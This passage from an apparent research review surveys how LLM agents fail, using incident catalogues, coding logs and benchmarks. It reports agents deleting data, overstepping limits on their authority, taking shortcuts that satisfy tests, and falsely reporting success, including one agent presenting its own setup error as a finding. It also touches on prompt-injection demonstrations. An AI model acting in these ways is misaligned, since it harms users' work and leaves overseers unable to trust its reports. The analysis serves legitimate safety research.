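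The GitHub reports show a similar pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas found a failure to prioritize instructions in 244 of their 547 incidents. They found blindness to security risks in 141, hallucination in 136, misconfigured tools or interfaces in 134, and shortcuts that satisfy a test without solving the problem in 122. Failure to retrieve the right context contributed to 105, and overactive safety filters to 15.

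The count for hallucination depends heavily on whether annotators record it as a type of failure or as a contributing factor. Three of the study's failure types are kinds of hallucination, such as inventing a software package, and together they have only 12 labels. As a contributing factor, hallucination appears in about a quarter of incidents. A hallucination can start a failure that ends as something else, such as a deleted file, so counting only outcomes understates its role.

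But some of the 136 incidents are doubtful cases. In one, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file, concluded that a working site's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. The agent's belief was false, but the notes supported it. Under the narrower definition of hallucination, this is a case of stale context, and the fix would be to make the agent check the live code first.

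These factor labels are less reliable than the failure types. Bug reports rarely include the full trajectory, so the annotators relied on the user's account, and sometimes on the agent's. When one user complained, the agent replied that it had taken shortcuts by commenting out code, and Al Hasan and Biswas cite this as an example of exploiting a reward. But the agent's admission may be false, because a model generates an admission by the same process as a false report of success, and an angry user makes an admission more likely.

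The study also can't show whether models or infrastructure cause more breakdowns. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six agent frameworks because the issues on their pages were mostly about interface bugs, local setups and connection errors. This makes sense in a study of model failures, but it removes much of the evidence that infrastructure causes breakdowns. In a sample of 15 incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffold, but they recognize that the sample is too small to support a conclusion.

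### Real harm and staged attacks

Catalogues of public incidents cover more kinds of agents, but they mix accidents with attacks that researchers staged. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, and two more conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had supposedly deleted a season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

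Of the 199 incidents that met the inclusion criteria, 72 caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 came from AI companies' evaluations of their own models, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The mix of causes is very different among the 72 alone.

| Root cause | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
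| Untrusted instruction: obeyed text in a web page, email or file | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority: took a drastic step with no confirmation or limit | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach: left the scope of the task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target: acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard: broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Untrusted component, fabrication, failed recovery or manipulation | 30 | 9 |

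Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the catalogue's 89 demonstrations but only 2 of its 72 real cases. Some successful attacks have probably gone undetected, so 2 may be too low, but 62 of the real cases had no attacker. A ranking based on the whole catalogue would put prompt injection far ahead of every other cause. A ranking of actual breakdowns should therefore exclude the demonstrations, which show only what is possible. The most common harm in the real cases was data loss, which occurred in 32 of them.

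Instruction disregard accounts for about 10% of the real cases, far below the 40% in the coding studies, partly because the labeling rules give each incident a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. An incident in which an agent breaks a rule and deletes the wrong database can therefore count under only one heading. "Wrong target" also describes a result more than a cause. An agent might act on the wrong database because it invented a path, broke a rule or failed to identify the database as live.

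The labels are somewhat unstable too. A language model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels and chose a different root cause for 17. That is more than twice the number of instruction-disregard cases, so the order of the smaller categories isn't reliable. Like Al Hasan and Biswas, Wang and colleagues left out failures of the vendor's own infrastructure. They included only incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm.

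In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 cases in which an AI system did damage with no attacker involved, including the deletion of a production database at PocketOS, a car-rental software company. They sorted 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed them by hand. They published the analysis through Cyera, which sells data security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

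Their subtotals are unreliable. The text and the chart give different breakdowns of the 137 cases that they classify as real-world damage.

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |

The chart's figures add up to 138. The three main categories, including real-world damage, add up to 218 rather than 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one category. The cases also include robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which are a different kind of system from LLM agents. Deletion ranks first in both versions, and data loss ranks first in Wang and colleagues' real cases, so deletion's top ranking is probably right. The ratio of financial harm to hidden corruption is unknown.

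### Why the share of severe failures varies so much

In Tang and colleagues' chat logs, 90.50% of episodes only wasted the programmer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% did easily reversible damage to the system, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. The remaining 1% did no damage, or none visible in the log. In most of the 11, the agent overstepped explicit limits on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. Nine of the 11 affected not just the code but also the state of the whole project or systems outside it.

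The 0.07% figure is uncertain. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity labels for only 64 of 100 episodes, and the experts agreed with each other on 71. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. Such damage was rare with either model, but the true rate could be ten times higher than 0.07% and still be consistent with both results.

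Severe harm was also rare partly because programmers were watching. Only 9.33% of episodes have a visible resolution in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the programmer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself without pushback. The low severity therefore applies to supervised agents, and an agent running unsupervised overnight could do much more harm.

Al Hasan and Biswas's GitHub incidents look far more serious. On a five-point scale, they rated 176 of the 547 incidents as high and 150 as critical, about 60% in total. Users reported degraded systems in 411 incidents, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48. Bug fixing and setup tasks produced over 65% of the incidents. About two thirds of the incidents in each of these categories were high or critical, compared with under half for optimization and documentation.

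These results are compatible because hardly anyone files a bug report after having to repeat an instruction to an agent, but someone who has lost a month's work might. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent failures (1%) are serious. If users report half of the serious failures and one in 300 of the others, the bug tracker receives 50 serious reports and 33 minor ones, so about 60% of the reports are serious. These figures are made up, but the reporting rates seem plausible.

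The definitions of "severe" also differ. Al Hasan and Biswas include repairable damage in their high grade, and Tang and colleagues might have classed some of that damage as easy to reverse.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how the selection of records affects the share that involve real harm. Of its 487 public records, 202 describe accidents and events in the wild, and 179 of these (89%) involved real harm, compared with 5 (2%) of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Any overall percentage therefore depends mainly on the mix of record types. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 40% when records from the ten websites that supplied the most are excluded.

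| Source | What counts as one record | Records | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A breakdown that drew a programmer's complaint | 16,118 | 0.07% hard to reverse |
| Kumar and colleagues | A public disclosure in which a generative AI system acted | 336 | 24% with real harm |
| Wang and colleagues | A verified incident that an agent's action caused | 199 | 36% with harm in the wild |
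| Al Hasan and Biswas | A GitHub issue that annotators confirmed as a safety failure | 547 | 60% high or critical |

These percentages don't measure how likely a run is to end badly, because nobody has a count of all agent runs. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety. NASA warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common.

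Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring a real rate because they know how many sessions they examined. They found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, or at most one in every 1,870 sessions. At that rate, a programmer who runs ten sessions every working day would see one about every nine months, or about once a month if the true rate is ten times higher. The estimate covers only people who agree to publish their logs, mostly early adopters, and excludes private company projects.

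Trends have the same problem as rates. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Halamish and Tokarev saw a jump beginning in December 2025 and attribute it to the growing autonomy of coding agents. They may be right, but the use of these agents also grew quickly over the same period, and we can't separate the effect of autonomy from that of wider use with incident counts alone.

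Tang and colleagues found, however, that breakdowns per 100 user messages fell by about 0.8 each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of the decline may reflect a shift from editors, which have 13.2 breakdowns per 100 messages, to terminals, which have 5.1. Constraint violations and misreporting made up a growing share of breakdowns, while the shares of faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Because breakdowns became less frequent per message, this doesn't mean that agents now break more rules than before. The share of constraint violations rose in both editors and terminals, but the rise in misreporting's share wasn't statistically significant in either.

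Forgetting may have become less common too. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 22 reports of it in September 2025 and 5 in January 2026. They suggest that models with longer context windows could be the reason, but the reports don't consistently name the model version.

### Failures missing from the records

An incident gets into these collections only if someone notices it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of the software that serves language models, distinguishes loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones that pass every standard health check. Engineers usually fix loud failures within hours or days because they set off alarms. Silent failures persist, and they rarely appear in bug trackers because most deployments cannot detect them.

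*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had over 4,000 automated tests. About 70% came to light only because a person read the agent's output and noticed a problem.

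In four of the 22 failures, the model turned bad input into false content. One began when a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sent it to the user in a routine digest. The other 18 were mostly ordinary software and operations problems, such as error messages lost between components and skipped deployment steps.

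This is nearly the reverse of the coding complaints, where most failures are attributed to the model. Wu's list covers only silent failures in one system, and nobody independent checked the classification, so 18 to 4 isn't a general ratio. But the list suggests that collections based on visible model behavior miss many infrastructure failures. Wu's list is also incomplete, since it can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

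Companies also decide what to disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organization METR, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 18 from METR's own tests, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its scope and acted deceptively. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

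Openness can therefore make a company look worse. Wang and colleagues collected 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 22 involving Google's. They think these numbers probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from those companies' own evaluations.

Random variation is also missing from the labels these collections give their reported incidents, because each report describes a single run. Readers can't tell from one run whether the same agent would have succeeded on a second attempt, so the missing labels aren't evidence against random variation as a cause of failure.

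### The weight of coding agents

All of Tang and colleagues' sessions and all of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents come from coding. Coding is also the largest setting in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accounting for 67 of the 199 incidents and 21 of the 25 with a wrong target. Halamish and Tokarev report that coding agents with access to a command line or code repository caused almost all of the deletions in their data.

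Programming is an unusual job for an agent because programmers write down many explicit rules and check the results quickly, so broken rules are easy to spot. They can undo most mistakes with version control, which keeps the severity of failures in the chat logs low. But a coding agent with command-line access can delete a company's database in seconds, and failures like that get reported in the news. A refund agent usually has far less power to destroy data, but it may have no way to get a payment back.

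Even within coding, the mix of failures differs between terminals and editors. Constraint violations make up about half of the episodes in terminals and a third in editors, while faulty code is nearly three times as common in editors. Among cases where an agent damages the system, 7.82% of those in terminals affect something outside the project, compared with 1.60% of those in editors.

There is very little evidence outside coding. Wang and colleagues' catalogue has only five incidents with customer-facing agents. The root cause of two of them was fabrication, meaning that the agent stated something false and someone relied on it. None of the 67 coding incidents had this root cause. Five incidents are too few to support a ranking, but hallucination could easily matter more for a support agent than the coding data suggest.

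## How agents fail on multi-step benchmarks

A benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks and checks every result, which fills several gaps in the field records. Bug trackers don't record the total number of agent runs, but a researcher who tests five models on 51 tasks knows there were 255. A program can check each outcome, so a failure counts even if no user would have noticed it. The researcher also keeps the full trajectory of every run and can compare failed runs with successful ones.

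### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the best-known attempt to classify failed runs, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied systems in which several LLM agents work together, such as ChatDev, where agents act as the staff of a software company. ChatDev completed only a third of its programming tasks correctly. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still use the categories.

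Annotators each spent more than 20 hours reading over 150 trajectories from five systems and writing down the problems they saw, without a fixed list of causes. Three annotators then independently labeled five trajectories using a first draft of the taxonomy, but their agreement was poor (kappa of 0.24). They rewrote, split and merged the definitions over further rounds until kappa reached 0.88. Newcomers would probably agree less, because these annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. OpenAI's o1 model, given the same definitions, agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77.

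The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. Some of them correspond to the five suspected factors, but most don't.

| Group | Failure modes | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role | Instruction neglect |
| Specification issues | Repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | None |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | Overconfidence, loosely |
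| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning | None |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking incorrectly | Overconfidence, loosely |

MAST has no failure mode for hallucination, sycophancy or random variation. If an agent invents an order number, the failure could count as disobeying the task, drifting off it or checking incorrectly, depending on what the agent did next. MAST therefore can't show that hallucination is rare.

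The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of percentages. Verification failures make up 21% in one diagram and 31% in another. Specification issues are the largest group in both, at 42% and 37%.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from system design, and that better models alone won't fix them. Part of their evidence is that clearer roles and a changed structure improved ChatDev's results by only 15.6%. This shows that the fixes they tried weren't enough, but it gives little evidence about what a better model would do.

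### Failed and successful runs in IT operations

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work. The agent, built with Codex, had to find the causes of simulated outages. It was scored on recall, the share of true causes that appeared in its answer.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
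|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with an action that didn't match the reasoning | 31% | 92% (failed runs only) | 94% |
| Runs that lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The weaker models' failed runs each contained around five failure modes, so labeling one as the cause of failure would be close to arbitrary. It is more useful to compare failed runs with successful ones. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, because a troubleshooter often has to recheck a measurement to see whether a service is recovering. Agents also frequently disobeyed the task specification, for example by using the wrong tool format, and still diagnosed the problem correctly.

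This is very different from the complaints about coding agents, where broken constraints rank first. Both findings can be true because ITBench scores only the diagnosis, so an agent that breaks a rule loses no points unless doing so leads it to a wrong answer. A programmer who said "don't touch this file" cares if the agent changes it, even if the resulting code works.

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. For Gemini 3 Flash, they report 52% more of it in failed runs than in successful ones. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped before checking them against the evidence, which they call overconfidence. But they later contradict themselves by listing incorrect verification among the failures agents recover from.

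The association is also partly circular. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has either skipped its checks or checked badly, so a label for bad verification will separate failures from successes almost by definition. Bad verification is a masking factor here, because something else made the diagnosis wrong and the agent failed to notice.

Some other failure modes that distinguished failed runs from successful ones don't fit the five factors well. Kimi K2 often identified the correct next step but then ran a redundant or irrelevant command, and it tended to quit early or loop indefinitely. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate. A scaffold can cause such forgetting, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because Gemini ran in an agent built the same way and never lost its history.

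Better scaffolding may still be the best fix. Sebin and colleagues cite earlier MAST experiments in which prompt changes improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as software that enforces stopping rules, improved it by up to 53%. The two figures come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

### How the counting rule affects the ranking

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz et al., ICML 2026) classifies failures by the ability the agent lacked. It covers about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The models ranged from a very small version of Qwen3 to GPT-5.4 Mini, so none was at the frontier.

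TRACE divides failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and outcome evaluation failures. In the refund example, paying before looking up the order would be an action–plan failure. Overlooking that the payment tool returned "pending" would be a monitoring failure, and telling the customer that the money had arrived would be an outcome evaluation failure. The last category is close to overconfidence. Hallucination doesn't belong to a single category, because an agent can invent an order number when it acts or a tool result when it monitors.

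Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, and attributed them to missing skills such as state tracking and policy adherence. This supports lack of skill as an alternative explanation to the five factors. But "poor policy adherence" mostly restates that the agent broke a rule, as does the top cause in the coding logs.

*AgentRx* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between agents that ignore a directive despite having enough information and agents that break a constraint because they misunderstood what the user wanted. Only the first is instruction neglect. But its category for ignored directives also includes unnecessary tool calls, which may not break any instruction. *Diagnosing with Insights* instead treats unfollowed instructions as a type of reasoning failure, alongside missing and wrong context.

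Researchers also differ in which errors they count. *TRAIL* (2025) annotates every error, finding 841 in 148 trajectories, an average of 5.68 each. *Aegis* (2025) counts one failure per run, the first unsuccessful subtask, and ignores slips that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. If an agent looks up an invented order number, fails to find the customer's order and then reports that the refund is complete, *Aegis* would count only the lookup, while *TRAIL* would also count the false report. Counting only first failures lowers the ranking of factors that mask earlier errors, such as overconfidence.

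### Agents that stop before the work is done

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder kind of setup task. Each agent received a published paper, its code and an almost empty computer, and had to install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden test then ran a short version of the experiment. The researchers' own setup scripts passed on all 51 tasks, so the tasks were possible.

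Five models made 255 attempts and failed 181 of them. In 82 failures, a general check found a crash, a missing package or a compilation error. The other 99 (54.7% of failures) passed the general check but didn't produce the results the experiment required. With only the general check, the pass rate would have been 68% instead of 29%.

In 102 of the failed runs, the agent stopped on its own before it ran out of time or steps. It also had to write a short report on the setup.

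| Model | Pass rate | Failed runs | Agent chose to stop | Of these, reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.1% | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.5% | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.8% | 45 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.8% | 47 | 42 | 17 |

When the three stronger models stopped voluntarily and had failed, they reported success every time. The two weaker models reported success in 28 of 70 such cases and partial success in another 32. Wang and colleagues count those 32 as mismatches between report and result, which seems harsh, since an agent that fails and reports a partial setup has been fairly honest. Excluding them leaves 60 false success reports, a third of all failures.

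These 60 cases correspond to overconfidence, although the agents usually did test their work. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It wrote a test with a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The real experiment crashed because the agent had not installed a required package. Cases like this are partly due to the benchmark's prompt, which included the instruction to "run a simple test".

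These installations broke because of faults like incompatible package versions and missing graphics drivers, not because of overconfidence. Those are mostly failures of skill, and an agent that noticed them would still have had to repair them. In successful runs, agents read the logs or changed the command after 52.9% of failed commands, compared with 36.3% in failed runs, where they more often waited or retried.

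### Damage in successful runs

A run can also pass its test and still cause harm. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of tests, one for task completion and one for a specific harm.

In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script repeatedly must not add the same content twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file is correct, so the task test passes, but the user has lost the original source file.

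Chen and colleagues started with 200 ordinary command-line tasks. A language model slightly changed the requests, either leaving something unspecified or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for the harm that might result. If an agent completed the changed task and caused the harm, the task became a candidate. The researchers kept the 150 of 1,046 candidates that two judge models rated highest, then used them to test four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark.

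| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

On average, the models completed 95.1% of tasks, but only 37.0% without causing harm. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the highest completion rate and the highest rate of harm, so a high success score can come with a lot of damage. Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led weaker models to cause harm, so the 58.2% rate of harmful success doesn't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. It does show that stronger models cause harm on many of the same tasks.

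These harms are hard to assign to any of the five factors. The agent that emptied the file followed its instructions, invented nothing and was under no pressure from a user. Overconfidence might explain why it didn't ask first, but the simplest description is that it chose a destructive method when a safe one was available. In AgentRx's terms, this is closer to misunderstanding the user's intent than to ignoring a directive.

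*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested for a wider range of side effects, using 11 measures and about 7,400 tasks based on 115 code projects. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed the goal in only 2% of file-management tasks, but it deleted files without being asked in 12% of them and modified unrelated files in 8%. The models tested are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

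Two of the measures have misleading names. Do and colleagues report a 98.5% failure rate for reading files and present it as agents acting without reading what they need. The measure also counts agents that read more files than necessary, which is a much smaller problem. "Instruction Following" counts any run that missed the task's objective, whatever the reason, so it measures overall failure more than failure to follow instructions. The language model used to score it matched human annotators only 72% of the time.

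Comparing frameworks, the software that serves as the scaffold, is more informative. On code-generation tasks, GPT-5 missed the objective 9.5% of the time in smolagents, 18.0% in OpenHands and 70.8% in Agno. Because the model stayed the same, this is a counterfactual test of the scaffold, and the differences come from the framework or from how the model interacts with it. A gap this wide is unlikely to be an artifact of a judge with 72% agreement.

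Do and colleagues also tried to prevent the misbehavior. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect relevant files first, barely changed the average misbehavior rate, which rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Combining selected rules with more restrictive editing tools lowered the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%, respectively. If agents misbehaved mainly because nobody had told them the rules, the extra rules should have helped more. The agents may have neglected the new rules too, but either way the tools made more difference.

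### The newest models on real work

Most of these benchmarks tested models that have since been replaced by better ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, has tested newer models on tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee. The six included the two in the title, which rank highest on Epoch's index of model capabilities.

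In an earlier round of the same tests, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They suggested promising research directions but struggled to plan feasible experiments. Epoch also asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its own style, but the result was too cluttered to communicate effectively. These failures look more like limits of skill or judgment than any of the five factors, since a cluttered chart can be accurate in every detail.

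In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This case is harder to classify because the conclusion was false, which suggests hallucination, but it came from real data. The agent made a skill error when it set up the experiment, then was too confident in its setup to suspect it had caused the failures.

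Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether agents could invent a new machine learning technique. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gains from a method that human researchers had published, and the paper's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

The models succeed at some tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A checklist of broken rules and invented facts covers less of what goes wrong in open-ended work.

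### Errors in the benchmarks

A failed run is evidence against an agent only if the benchmark is correct. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. An incorrect answer key can cause a correct run to be scored as a failure, and an annotator who believes the run failed will probably blame some part of it.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort failure studies more as agents improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of 100 tasks, spread evenly, and an agent handles 90 of the tasks correctly. The key marks 9 of those correct runs as failures. It also records at most 10 real failures, so about half of the recorded failures are false. If the agent handled only 50 tasks correctly, 5 of about 50 recorded failures would be false. An error rate that was tolerable in a 2024 benchmark can therefore make a 2026 study of failures unreliable.

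Researchers can check whether a benchmark's tasks are faulty. DeployBench's reference scripts passed every task, which rules out tasks that nobody could complete. For VeriHarm-Bench, three annotators reviewed a sample of 25 tasks and judged 21 (84%) valid. If 16% of all 150 tasks are invalid and all of those counted as harmful successes, the harmful success rate among the valid tasks would still be about 50%. The sample is small and the annotators agreed only moderately, so the true rate could be lower, but faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the whole result.

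### Missing users and live systems

DeployBench and VeriHarm-Bench give an agent one request and no further user input, whereas real users change their minds, answer questions and complain. In the coding logs that Tang and colleagues studied, agents fixed most of the resolved breakdowns only after the programmer pushed back. Without that pushback, agents will fail more often on a benchmark than they would under supervision. A benchmark without users can also undercount failures that users trigger. For example, an agent can't give in to a customer's false claim if there is no customer, so the absence of sycophancy from these results is very weak evidence that agents avoid it.

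Some benchmarks simulate the user, such as τ-bench, which has a language model play the customer. τ-bench also repeats each task, which is necessary for measuring random variation. Unlike real customers, who may contradict themselves halfway through a refund, simulated customers follow a script.

A benchmark usually starts each run from a clean state, with working services and no other users changing the data. This removes many of the outages and conflicts that agents meet in deployment, so the failures that remain will mostly look like the model's fault. Researchers accept this because live systems are harder to reproduce, and they could not have compared GPT-5 across three frameworks if a different service had been down each time. They could add the faults back deliberately, for example by running the same tasks with and without a failing payment service.

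## Random variation in outputs and the build-up of errors

Many benchmarks run each task only once per model, so, like incident reports, they can't distinguish a task that the agent always fails from a single bad run, and a retry only helps with a bad run. Long tasks add a separate problem, because an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step may still make one somewhere in several hundred steps. Either problem can occur without the other, though people tend to call both randomness. For example, an agent that repeats the same 300 steps every time, with the same mistake at step 212, has no random variation.

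### Where the variation comes from

A model normally picks each token partly by chance, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. In practice, the output often varies, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

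Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in many random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and it may split up its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a refund request sent at noon can be processed with slightly different arithmetic from an identical request sent at midnight. People often attribute this variation to the many cores of a graphics chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but a chip that performed the same large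 multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

Rounding differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied for most probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. In an agent, the new text might contain a different tool call, which returns different data, so the two runs can end up very different.

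According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 distinct outputs. Rewriting the software so that batch size no longer affected the model's calculations made all 1,000 outputs identical, but slowed the test from 26 seconds to 42. This change makes only the model repeatable. An agent's tools may still return new search results or changed database records, and customers rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

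### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on each task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

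| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A benchmark that runs each task once would probably score them about the same. Pass@k suits work that someone can check easily, such as code with a good set of tests, because one success in eight is enough. Pass^k suits a refund agent, which has to get the same kind of request right for every customer. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success on all of *k* attempts for this reason.

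The last row of the table shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task over repeated runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. Agent B scores 1 on every task, including those it always fails, so high consistency doesn't mean that an agent performs well.

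The measure is slightly too high when there are few runs, so real agents may be less consistent than their scores indicate. With five runs per task, an agent whose success on each run is a coin flip would score 0.2 on average, because five flips can never split evenly, and agent A would score about 0.71.

### Five runs per task for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used this measure in the broadest study of agent reliability so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and research, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

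Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model checked the τ-bench trajectories for broken rules.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Their token use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict. Removing τ-bench's faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency, so wrong answer keys can't explain the result.

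Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula could also explain part of the pattern, because a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for it.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. They had more trouble with paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning, which is odd because a broken tool seems like a bigger obstacle than "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". The amount of trouble varied a lot between models, and the newest did modestly better. The injected faults covered only some of those agents meet in deployment, and GPT-4o's paraphrases might occasionally have lost a detail that mattered.

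Calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate) had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every run and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to choose which runs to check.

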